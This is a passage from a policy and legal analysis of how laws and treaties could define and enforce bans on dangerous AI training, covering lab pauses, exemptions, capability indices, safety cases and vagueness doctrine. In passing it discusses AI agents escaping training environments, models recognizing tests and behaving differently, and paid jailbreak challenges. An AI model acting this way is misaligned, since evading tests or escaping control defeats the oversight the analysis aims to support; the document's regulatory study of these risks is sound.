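| "Deployment-focused" reinforcement learning | Continues | Paused if meant for a product | Paused if meant for a product |
| "Higher-risk" environments | Continues | Probably continues | Probably paused |
| Training with "tool-use" | Continues | Paused if the model runs its code | Paused |

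Whether training is "deployment-focused" depends on its purpose, which seems an odd criterion for a safety pause, because an agent can escape from a research experiment as easily as from product work. A company could also move a run into or out of the pause by changing its plans for the finished model. "Higher-risk" fits the danger better, but it requires a ranking of environments and a cutoff for the pause, and outsiders can't work out either from the label.

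Tool use is the most promising of the three for a legal text, because an inspector can see whether the training software lets a model run code or open a connection. But the phrase "defined broadly" leaves the scope unclear, and tool use could include using a calculator or searching the company's own documents. A drafter could narrow the category to training in which "the model's output can run code, or send data outside the training environment". That would still cover most training of coding assistants, so a permanent ban would end a large part of the industry.

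Other work continued during each pause. OpenAI had separately put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and restarted it on August 28, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, on September 1, the day after it described its pause. Taken literally, OpenAI's September wording would allow its strongest models to answer questions without tools, and weaker models to continue as before. The Associated Press reported that training would resume once OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards, so the company itself would decide when to end the pause.

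OpenAI had used another approach on August 7, when it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet strengthened controls, as Reuters reported. This wording restricts the conditions under which people do the work, so a team could resume by meeting them. It suits a company that wants its staff to adopt safeguards quickly, but it wouldn't suit a treaty based on the view that no available safeguard is good enough.

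Loose labels work inside a company because managers know about every training run, can settle doubtful cases quickly, and don't impose criminal penalties for mistakes. The pauses don't show that a regulator could apply the same labels, but they suggest that large developers can sort their training by purpose, environment and access to tools. A law could therefore require developers to report their training under those headings.

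### Allowed unless banned, or banned unless authorized

A ban on categories of training also needs a default rule for kinds that nobody foresaw. In most countries, people may sell a new kind of chair unless a law forbids it, but may not sell a new medicine until an authority approves it. If training is allowed unless banned, the first company to find an unforeseen dangerous method can use it lawfully. If training is banned unless authorized, every company with an unforeseen method has to apply first, even if the method is harmless.

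MIRI's draft combines the two defaults by size, and only the smallest training runs need no approval. Under Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It*, an exception for work such as medical technology or safety evaluations needs a two-thirds majority of the treaty's Executive Council, and the Director-General must judge that the work is carried out safely. The United States and China are the Council's only initial members, so a two-thirds majority requires both, and either could veto the other's medical project.

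After a pause, the Sanders–Casar bill would require federal approval before advanced AI systems are deployed, the Los Angeles Times reports. According to Roll Call, companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. That timing could leave a gap, because a company might train an advanced model and use it internally for months before asking for final approval. The separate ban on precursor characteristics would close the gap only for models that display such a characteristic. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hopes for medical breakthroughs.

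ControlAI's bill allows training unless it falls under one of the bans or breaches the precautions, and it has no exemption for narrow systems or safety research. A developer charged with intentional development can't rely on having done the work as an adjunct to research for other purposes. This creates a problem for testers who briefly train a model to reveal a hidden ability. If the UK's AI Security Institute did that with a hacking test, it would be training a model to bring out a precursor skill. The bill binds the Crown, so being part of the government wouldn't exempt the institute. The institute could argue that it had only revealed an ability that was already there, but an exemption in the bill would be safer.

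### How exemptions stretch

An exemption for existing models gives developers a reason to finish as many large models as they can before the law takes effect. A drafter can remove that reason by setting the cutoff at the date the government announced the bill. The exemption also has to address updates, since companies keep training a model after release and often keep its name. MIRI's draft does this through its limit on post-training.

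"Narrow" can describe a model's training, its abilities or its advertising. A system that only reads X-rays is narrow in all three senses. The example model's developer might call it narrow because customers use it only for coding and security, but it learned from general text, and a model that can write programs can use them for many other tasks. Similarly, a self-driving car has a single use, but it may contain a large language model that interprets road signs, talks to passengers and could do much else. A safer definition would require narrow training data as well as a narrow use, and a test showing that the model performs poorly outside its field.

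Narrow models can also be harmful. A model that can only design proteins may still help somebody make a toxin, so a ban that covers biological weapons can't exempt a model merely for being specialized.

Safety research is the hardest label to limit, because much of it uses the same techniques as other AI research. Teaching a model to find flaws in other companies' software can protect those companies, but it also gives the model skills that could be used to attack them. Researchers who want to learn how a model comes to deceive people sometimes train one to deceive. Some developers hope that AI systems will do much of the safety research, but this work would involve designing "feedback, reward or self-correction mechanisms", which the UK bill includes in its definition of automated AI research. If the law exempted this research, a company could build an automated laboratory for safety research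 and later use it for other AI research.

A drafter can attach conditions that don't depend on the researchers' motives. The law could require them to register the experiment beforehand, keep the model below a stated size and off the internet, and delete it afterwards unless an independent body lets them keep it. No product could use the model's parameters or output. A company that followed all these rules could still keep what its staff had learned, including which training tasks taught the model to hack fastest.

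## Whether one general test of danger can replace a list

Lists of forbidden abilities and kinds of training leave out whatever their drafters didn't think of. The UK bill names four skills, and a minister could add a fifth only after somebody had noticed the need for it. A law could avoid this problem by banning any dangerous AI system. If a model turned out to be very good at something nobody had feared, such as manipulating grain prices, its developer couldn't argue that the ban didn't apply because that ability wasn't listed.

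Such a law could have regulators test each system for danger, use a general ability score as a stand-in for danger, or make developers show that their systems are safe. Unlike the general-purpose criterion in the weapons treaties, none of these depends on what the owner intends.

### Why no test can judge every program

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every computer program, whether it will stop or run forever. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to every property of what a program computes, provided some programs have the property and others don't. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applied the same reasoning to whether a program will cause harm.

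The proof turns a test for harm into a test for whether a program eventually stops. Suppose a regulator had a procedure that always decided correctly whether a program would harm people. Someone could write a program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens the gates of a dam if it finds one. The program would harm people only if the search ended, so the regulator could use the procedure to find out whether such a number exists, a question mathematicians have been trying to answer since the 1740s. The same method works with any program in place of the search. The procedure could therefore decide whether any given program eventually stops, which Turing proved no procedure can do.

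The result rules out a test that is right about every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that useful tests of particular programs are still possible. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate tests also remain possible, with an error rate that can be very small but not zero. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, goes further and disputes that Rice's theorem settles the matter for traits such as being contained or moral, but still considers certainty a very high bar because it takes a mathematical proof about the system.

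The proof matters even less for the example model if its developer limits how long it may run. A regulator could then, in principle, run the model on every possible input up to the time limit and observe what it does. In practice, nobody could try more than a tiny fraction of the inputs, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens.

A law could also allow only systems that someone has proved safe. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the regulator would only have to check proofs and wouldn't have to determine whether systems without one are safe. Engineers already use proofs of this kind for restricted programs, such as software that schedules trains. But no one has a comparable proof for a large language model, so the law would ban all of them, including those that only translate letters.

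Even a perfect procedure would need somebody to define harm first. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the program contains an explicit operation that harms humans, but a regulator has no such operation to look for. Barnett uses the general label "catastrophically dangerous" and has to spell it out in four criteria. They cover a system that can cause catastrophic harm directly, one that can substantially help develop such a system, and one that somebody could modify to do either. Even this short list needs limits, because somebody could make almost any model dangerous with enough further training. A drafter would have to say how much modification counts.

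### Rare dangers and false alarms

Even if regulators agreed on what "dangerous" means and had a good test for it, most of the models it flagged could be safe. Suppose the test catches 90% of dangerous models and clears 95% of safe ones, and regulators apply it to 200 models, of which 2 are dangerous. On average, it flags 1.8 of the dangerous models (90% of 2) and 9.9 of the safe ones (5% of 198), or about 12 in total. Only about 15% of the flagged models are dangerous, even though the test classifies about 95% of all models correctly.

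The share depends heavily on how many dangerous models there are.

| Dangerous models among 200 | Models flagged | Share of flagged models that are dangerous | Dangerous models cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 15% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 27 | 67% | 2 |
| 60 | 61 | 89% | 6 |

Ten false alarms would be acceptable for finding two dangerous models if a flag only led to a closer look, but if it meant destroying the model and prosecuting its developer, most of the people punished would have done nothing dangerous. Regulators could reduce the false alarms by testing fewer models. For example, if a compute threshold left 20 models to test and both dangerous ones were among them, about two thirds of the flagged models would be dangerous. But if one of the dangerous models were small, the threshold would make things worse by excluding it from testing.

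A second test would also help if its errors were independent of the first test's. If it were equally accurate and a model had to fail both tests to be flagged, the share of flagged models that were dangerous would rise from 15% to 77%. But a dangerous model would have two chances to pass a test and avoid being flagged, so the share of dangerous models caught would fall from 90% to 81%.

Nobody knows how accurate a real test of danger would be. To measure how many dangerous models it catches, regulators need models they already know to be dangerous, and for superintelligence they have none. Even if they had ten and the test caught nine, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

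### What a clean record proves

A developer may offer a clean record as evidence that its system is safe. If the system has gone through n independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate that fits the record reasonably well is the one that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound. After 300 clean trials, the developer can claim a failure rate below 1%. Claiming a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. For a limit of 5%, the formula gives 60 trials, fewer than the 72 needed with the two-sided interval used for the hacking tests.

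A failure rate that sounds low can still allow many failures. A product that handles 10 million requests a day and fails once in 10,000 would fail 1,000 times a day. To support a claim of fewer than one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million trials without a failure.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which they often don't. Testers may repeat similar requests, in which case they learn little more from 30,000 trials than from 3,000. Users connect the system to new tools, and some deliberately look for a request that makes it fail. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) describes a case in which Zou and colleagues paid testers to make an AI system produce harmful output. In 3,000 hours of testing, no one succeeded on all ten test cases, although many succeeded on some. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several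 people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Even a very large number of trials proves little about a system that can recognize a test and behave differently during it.

Whether the example model counts as dangerous depends on whether the test measures its capability or its propensity. It has already completed a simulated attack when testers asked for one, so later trials can't show that it lacks the capability. To test its propensity, its developer could give it 30,000 ordinary coding tasks, each a million tokens long, which would take about eight days on 16 H100 chips. If it never attacked anything unasked, the results would support a claim that it does so in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such tasks. Because a general test of danger doesn't specify which concern the law covers, a regulator concerned about criminals would call the model dangerous, while one concerned about escaping AI might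 clear it.

### A score for general ability

A law could avoid the word "dangerous" by banning systems above a certain level of general ability. One possible measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

Averaging the results would be unfair, because models take different benchmarks and some benchmarks are much harder than others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, instead puts the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on a single scale. The method resembles one used in education to compare students who sat different exams. It predicts each result with this formula:

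expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A benchmark's slope is how sharply scores rise around that point as ability increases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with an ability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML, where the slope is gentle, and 72% on ARC-AGI, where it is steep. A statistical program estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark results alone. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

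As a trigger, the index has an advantage over training compute. GPT-4.5 probably used more training compute than GPT-5, though GPT-5 is more capable. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at about 138 on the index, twelve points below GPT-5, so a cutoff between the two scores would have stopped only GPT-5. The index also doesn't depend on how a developer splits its training runs or counts synthetic data.

But Epoch AI's general index measures general ability, not harm. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so 34 had to be added to make a separate cyber index. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strong hacking model, has a score on the cyber index but none on the general one, so a ban triggered by the general index would have had no score for it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also warns that specialized models can get low scores despite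 being very capable in their own field. A model built for designing toxins might therefore easily escape such a ban.

The uncertainty in the scores would matter for any cutoff near the frontier. The table lists the models released by the end of July 2026 whose 90% intervals include 160, according to Epoch AI's figures from early September.

| Model | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
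| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 158.9 | 156.4–161.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |

A ban on scores above 160 would cover four of these models. It would cover none if the whole interval had to be above 160, and all seven if developers had to show that the whole interval was below it. The intervals are five or six points wide, or about five months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

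A model's score can change even if the model doesn't. Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so new results for other models can shift it slightly, and Epoch AI may one day revise the two fixed points of the scale. A model at 159.8 could become illegal because somebody added a benchmark. A statute could prevent this by freezing one edition of the index, but the frozen benchmarks would eventually become too easy to distinguish the strongest models from one another.

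Developers now have a reason to score as high as they can, and Epoch AI warns that some optimize for benchmarks. A ban would give them a reason to score low. They could also avoid getting a score by having fewer than four results between 10% and 90%, the minimum the index requires. A law would therefore need to require an official body to run the benchmarks.

The example model would probably score in the 130s. Meta's Llama 3.3, which also has 70 billion parameters, scores 127, and DeepSeek gained about seven points when it used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1. A cutoff of 160 would therefore exclude the example model. A cutoff of 130 would probably cover it, along with more than a hundred other models, but its hacking would have almost no effect on whether it was covered.

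An index may work better as a warning system for the whole field. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests using it to detect sudden accelerations, which some researchers expect if AI begins to automate AI research. Epoch AI considers changes in the rate of progress meaningful even though the absolute scores are not. A treaty could tighten its limits if the yearly rise doubled from 14 points to 28. The warning would come slowly, because after three months the faster rise would have added only 3.5 extra points, less than the uncertainty in a single model's score.

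### Making the developer show safety

Regulators in several industries already avoid listing every danger by requiring the operator to argue that its system is safe, in what is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". The operator breaks a main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence.

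In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for training the most advanced models. That month its chief global affairs officer also called for mandatory national rules based on capabilities (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). A safety case is harder to make before training than before release, because the model doesn't exist yet. A developer would have to rely on tests of earlier models, forecasts of the new one's capabilities, and evidence that it can't escape the training environment.

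A regulator could attach a numerical risk limit to the safety case. Suppose a developer has to show that a training run has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. It might argue as follows:

- the chance that the model will be able to cause a catastrophe is 10%
- if it is able to, the chance that it will try is 1%
- if it tries, the chance that the safeguards will fail is 5%.

Multiplying these estimates gives a risk of 1 in 20,000, well within the limit. But if each estimate should be three times higher, the risk is 27 times higher, about 1 in 740. The estimates may also depend on one another. A model that is able and willing to cause a catastrophe might wait until the safeguards are weak. If the safeguards then fail half the time, the risk is 1 in 2,000, which is over the limit even if the other two estimates are right.

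A drafter has to choose whether the limit applies to a training run, a model, a company or the whole industry, and over what period. If the limit is 1% a year for each model, and 20 models each just meet it with independent risks, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe in a given year is 18%. In aviation, regulators want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer tests for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the figure from the known failure rates of parts. AI developers have no such rates for the three steps in the example.

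Reversing the burden of proof has a clear benefit when nobody knows whether a system is dangerous. A ban on dangerous systems would let the developer continue, while a duty to show safety would stop it. The developer also has most of the information and can be made to produce it. But the regulator would still have to define a term, "safe enough" instead of "dangerous". "Acceptably safe" in the definition of a safety case is just as open, and so is the "acceptable level" of risk that company policies aim for, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A very strict reading would amount to a total ban because no developer could ever meet the duty, while a lenient one would require only paperwork.

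Two developers could submit the same argument and evidence to different reviewers and get different answers. A published limit, a required method of calculation and a list of acceptable evidence would make this less likely, but together they would be the operational definition that the general duty was supposed to make unnecessary.

A general test would also still need a list of dangers, because a safety case covers only those its writer has thought of. A reviewer would want to check that the developer had considered hacking, biological weapons, escape and so on. The safety case would leave out the grain-price problem unless somebody raised it. This list is still easier to keep current than one in a statute, because each developer has to write a new list for each model and can learn from the last.

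A duty to show safety also needs a scope, or even the makers of spam filters would have to write safety cases. OpenAI's proposal covers "frontier" training, so the regulator would have to define "frontier", perhaps with a compute threshold. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, the example model's developer would not have to write a safety case.

If the duty did apply, the developer could argue that the model rarely succeeds even against an undefended network, that it doesn't attack unasked, and that the developer checks its customers' identities. These arguments might well satisfy a limit on catastrophes, but they would fail a limit of 1% on successful attacks, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%. The argument about customers would also fail if somebody stole the model. The verdict would depend on which harm the law required the developer to rule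 out.

### When to lift the ban

A temporary ban needs a test for when to lift it, and these tests are often as open to interpretation as the ban itself. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Finke quotes several conditions from the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, including an established consensus that there are working methods for aligning superintelligence (making it pursue the aims people intend), and a global development project that proceeds with "due caution".

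To apply a condition about consensus, somebody has to choose the experts, the question and the size of the majority required. Suppose a council asks 100 experts how likely it is that unrestricted AI development would cause human extinction within 25 years. Ninety put the risk below 10%, 55 below 1% and 20 below 0.1%. The experts broadly agree that the risk is below 10%, but not that it is below 1%, so the result depends on how much risk governments are willing to accept, which scientists can't decide for them. Finke adds that governments may weigh the dangers differently from the council. A government might worry more about mass unemployment than about AI systems escaping control, and would resent losing the decision.

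The council could answer narrower questions, such as whether anyone has built a capable system that withstands a fixed program of attacks by testers. A narrow question is easier to answer but may miss the danger, as a single benchmark may. People with money at stake would also work hard to satisfy the question's wording whether or not the risk had fallen, and opponents of AI might work equally hard to stop anyone from satisfying it.

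Finke grades possible conditions by how accurately they track the risk and how easily governments could verify them. The table gives four of them.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Ease of verification |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents have occurred | Medium | High |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High |
| Preparedness has improved, for example in the judgment of experts | High | Medium |

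"Medium" seems too high a rating for the absence of incidents. By the calculation for clean records, ten years without a catastrophe would still be consistent with a yearly chance of about 26%. Those years would also have passed under the ban, so they would be little evidence of what would happen without it. Finke accepts this last point and notes that someone who wanted to keep the ban could cause incidents on purpose.

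None of the treaties Finke surveyed, which include the main nuclear and biological ones, specifies criteria that would void it entirely. Finke therefore recommends that an AI agreement run for five years while a new organization works out such criteria. If the parties can't agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This is a practical way to postpone the definition, but a government that wants the ban to end could get its way by refusing every proposed criterion and then refusing the extension. Under the Statement, disagreement would keep the ban in place, because it continues until people agree that development is safe.

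A ban can also be lifted without anyone asking whether AI in general has become safe. Finke assumes a compute limit that rises in steps as conditions are met. If MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP doubled three times, to 8 × 10^24, a developer could legally train the example model from scratch, provided the separate limit on post-training rose too. Unless one of the conditions concerned hacking, nobody would have had to consider whether the model's ability to attack networks was acceptable.

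## Who settles unclear cases, and how vague a criminal ban may be

Even a carefully worded ban leaves unclear cases that somebody has to decide, such as whether one successful attack in ten runs makes a model dangerous. Developers need to know who decides, how long a decision takes and whether they can challenge it. If people can go to prison for misjudging what the ban covers, constitutional and human rights law also limit how vague the legislature may make it.

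### Four bodies that could decide

Under ControlAI's UK bill, the Home Secretary would settle most open questions by regulation. These include the details of the precursor skills and the precautions for developers, which the minister must justify in public and review at least every six months. Parliament would have a smaller role. Both Houses would have to approve adding a fifth precursor skill, but most other regulations would stand unless one House voted against them. The House of Commons last rejected any regulations this way in 1979.

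The bill seems meant to require approval by both Houses before a minister adds a precursor, accelerant, or banned research aim. But in the May 2026 text, the clause requiring approval refers to itself instead of the minister's power. Read literally, the bill would let a minister create a crime punishable by life imprisonment without a vote in Parliament.

The minister could also act against a single developer. If a precursor skill "has reached, or is approaching" a level that threatens national security, the minister could issue an emergency direction ordering the developer to stop work, even if the developer had broken no rule. A direction lasts up to six months, and the minister must give Parliament reasons for renewing it. A suspension notice requires a reasonable belief that somebody has broken the law or is likely to, but it has no maximum length. The bill provides no appeal against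 either. A developer would have to ask for judicial review, in which judges mostly consider whether a minister acted lawfully and reasonably, not whether the minister was right about the model.

Under MIRI's treaty draft, the US–Chinese Executive Council and its technical body would decide unclear cases. Scher and colleagues want only a few parties to have a say in changing the agreement, so that those parties can respond quickly. Two governments can act within days, but only if they agree. Most of the leading developers are in the US and China, and the two governments could easily agree on a reading of "dangerous AI research" that spared their own companies. A French or Indian company harmed by that reading would have no government on the council. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse and that inspections may leak sensitive information.

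The Sanders–Casar bill would give these decisions to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Stan, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Tom's Guide reports that the department could order a system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. The pause on advanced AI would start at once and end when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. If "fully staffed" means that every post is filled, Congress could prolong the pause by refusing to fund a few posts. A president could also shorten the pause by declaring a very small department complete.

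A president can normally dismiss the head of a cabinet department, so the meaning of "most domains" might change after an election. Courts would provide some stability. The Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) that US judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, although Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term.

The European Commission has limited power over what the EU bans. Article 5 of the AI Act lists the prohibited practices, and only the European Parliament and the member states' governments can amend it. The Commission must consider each year whether the list needs changing, and it issues guidelines on how to interpret it. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final ruling on what the law means. The Commission has more direct power over the largest general-purpose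 models, because it can adjust the compute threshold used to identify them unless the Parliament or the governments object. Its guidance has sometimes been late. It published the Article 5 guidelines two days after the bans took effect in February 2025, and it missed a February 2026 deadline for guidelines on high-risk systems.

| Decider | Speed | Who can check it | Likely pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
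| UK Home Secretary | Fast against one developer, slower for general rules | Parliament and the courts | The government's wish for investment, or its fear of blame |
| MIRI's council and technical body | Fast if both members agree | Each member checks the other | Protection of American and Chinese companies |
| US Department of AI | Slow until somebody has set it up | Congress and the courts | The president |
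| European Commission | Slow for new bans, faster for guidelines | The Parliament, the governments and the Court of Justice | Lobbying by companies and governments |

All four could suffer from regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because many of the people who know how to test the example model work for AI developers, used to, or would like to. Roll Call reports that a new board would give the US department scientific and technical advice, and an expert on that board might own shares in a company whose model is under review. A drafter can require members to sell such shares, but the department would still depend on what developers choose to tell it. Publishing each decision and the reasons for it, with trade secrets removed, would at least let other companies see whether they got the same treatment.

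### Presumptions

A presumption lets the authorities prove one fact and treat another as proved. MIRI and ControlAI each use one so that the authorities don't have to show how close a system is to superintelligence.

| | MIRI treaty draft | UK bill |
|---|---|---|
| The authorities must show | Unauthorized training above the compute limit | A material improvement in a precursor skill |
| They may then assume | The training was aimed at ASI | The work carried a substantial risk of developing ASI or making its development easier |
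| When the developer can tell | Before training | Usually after some training |
| Example model | Caught, since pre-training took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Probably caught, if the average number of attack steps rose from 6 to 14 |

MIRI's presumption would be false for the example model, whose developer wanted to sell a programming assistant. But the developer could easily have avoided the presumption by working out the size of the run in advance, then making it smaller or asking the council for an exception. The presumption would probably also become more accurate once a treaty was in force, because secretly training a model of this size after the whole industry had heard of the limit would be some evidence of bad intent.

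In the UK bill, the fact prosecutors prove is much further from the fact they may then assume. A model can become better at hacking and still be nowhere near able to defeat the British state. If 50 developers materially improved their models' hacking and only one ran a substantial risk of creating ASI, the presumption would be wrong about the other 49.

The UK bill also doesn't specify whether the developer may disprove the presumption. The next subsection, on breaches of the required precautions, applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", so a prosecutor could argue that ControlAI left those words out of the presumption on purpose.

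The presumption establishes only half of the reckless offense. Prosecutors must also show that the developer didn't give the risk due consideration, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge wouldn't have. But a breach of the precautions is enough to establish recklessness if it is materially connected with the risk and nobody produces contrary evidence. In the example, the developer rewarded the model for breaking into simulated machines, which the precautions would have to forbid. The developer would therefore start its trial with both halves of the offense presumed against it and would have to produce contrary evidence.

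The European Court of Human Rights allows presumptions in criminal law within reasonable limits. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), French customs law presumed that a man who collected a trunk of cannabis at a Paris airport had smuggled it. The court found no violation, because the French judges had weighed the evidence and hadn't applied the presumption automatically. A British judge would therefore probably let a developer disprove the UK presumption, for instance by showing that the model failed every test against a defended network. It would be safer to state in the bill that developers can do this.

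### How the EU explains a ban

Even a fairly narrow ban may require a lot of work from a regulator, as Article 5 of the AI Act shows. The Commission's guidelines on the article run to more than 130 pages. Among other things, Article 5 bans selling or using AI "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A call center might, for example, buy software that monitors calls and reports who sounds angry.

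The company first has to know what counts as an emotion. The Act's recitals give examples such as anger, sadness and amusement, and exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue, so software that detects a tired driver is outside the ban. The Commission's guidelines also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a typing rhythm. The clause itself doesn't contain this limit, which the Commission took from the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system. Software that judges an employee's mood only from the words in their emails is therefore allowed under this clause, even though it also infers emotions at work.

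Under the guidelines, a call center may not track its employees' anger through their voices, but this ban does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger. Both voices are on the same call, so the company would have to make sure the software analyzes only the customer's. The Commission reads the safety exception narrowly, so the exception doesn't help an employer who wants to look for stress or burnout among the staff. Job applicants have the same protection as employees.

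With the guidelines, a manager could classify most products of this kind, which would have been hard from the clause alone. That classification isn't final, because the guidelines don't bind the Court of Justice. The Commission was writing about products that companies already sold, so it could collect real examples and ask people about them. Guidelines on superintelligence would have to rely on imagined systems. They could still be useful for less capable systems, by confirming that spam filters and translation programs are legal.

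From December 2, 2026, the EU also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Which image generators such a ban covers depends heavily on whether it refers to a system's purpose, its capability or its lack of safeguards.

| Image tool | Ban by purpose | Ban by capability | Ban by missing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| App sold for undressing people in photographs | Banned | Banned | Banned |
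| General image generator with working filters | Allowed | Banned if users can get around the filters | Allowed |
| The same generator without filters | Allowed | Banned | Banned |

A purpose test misses an unfiltered general-purpose image generator, which may produce more abusive pictures than the specialized app because more people use it. A capability test could end the sale of most image generators. A safeguard test seems the most sensible for general products, but someone has to decide how good a filter must be, since one that stops 99% of a million attempts still lets 10,000 through.

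The example model, which has a lawful purpose but an unlawful capability, would be treated the same way under a similar ban on hacking tools. Under a safeguard test, the decision would depend on whether checking customers' identities is enough.

### What happens when companies classify themselves

Most legal categories depend on companies recognizing that they fall under them. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German nonprofit, tried to classify 106 business AI systems under the draft AI Act. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and couldn't decide on the other 40%. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore be from 18% to 58%, whereas the Commission had expected 5% to 15% across the market. The institute chose the systems itself and used an unfinished law, so the figure for the final Act may be lower. But the Act's high-risk categories describe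 familiar uses, such as hiring and credit, and should be easier to apply than "exceeds human cognitive performance".

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools, an unclear category, to publish a yearly bias audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law also requires.

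These low numbers don't prove that most employers broke the law. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human conclusion. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool counts, and outsiders can't see how it weighs a score against an interview. An employer without an audit may have no such tool, may have concluded in good faith that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

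Public officials disagree about the same law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Some of that gap probably comes from how thoroughly each side looked rather than how each read the law.

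A ban on advanced AI might work better than New York's law because it would apply to perhaps a dozen large developers rather than thousands of employers. A regulator could examine each developer closely instead of waiting for it to classify itself. But the UK bill's test of whether a model has a skill "independently" resembles New York's test of whether a tool outweighs human judgment, and a developer could arrange its paperwork so that a person appears to be in charge.

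### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

American judges can refuse to enforce a criminal law if it doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it is so vague that police and prosecutors can apply it as they like. A California law required people whom police stopped on the street to show "credible and reliable" identification. Police stopped Edward Lawson, who liked to walk at night, about fifteen times in under two years. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck the law down because each officer could decide what was credible enough.

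*Johnson v. United States* (2015) comes closest to the problem of banning dangerous AI. Federal law set a minimum of 15 years in prison for anyone caught with a gun after three convictions for a "violent felony". The definition listed some crimes, such as burglary, and added any other crime involving conduct that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". The government argued that Samuel Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barreled shotgun fell under this last clause.

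To apply the clause, judges had to imagine the ordinary way of committing Johnson's earlier crime, ignoring what he had done. They then had to estimate how often that imagined crime would injure somebody and decide whether the risk was "serious" enough. The law provided no method for making the estimate and no threshold for how much risk was too much. After failing to clarify the clause in four earlier cases, the Supreme Court held that these two uncertainties together made it too vague to enforce. The Court added that laws may still use terms such as "substantial risk" when a jury applies them to what a defendant really did.

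Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishing people for acts that weren't crimes when they committed them. The European Court of Human Rights has derived from this that the law must define crimes clearly enough for people to foresee the consequences of what they do. The court accepts more vagueness in laws that apply to professionals. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager had sold products, such as vitamin C, that only pharmacists could sell, and he complained that the definition of a medicine was unclear. The court rejected his complaint because a law may leave some borderline cases in doubt and a manager could be expected to take legal advice.

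The court reached a different result in *Liivik v. Estonia* (2009). An official who had helped privatize a state company was convicted of causing significant damage, although much of the supposed damage was a risk to state property and harm to the state's reputation. The court held that he couldn't have foreseen his conviction from such broad criteria.

### The two bills in court

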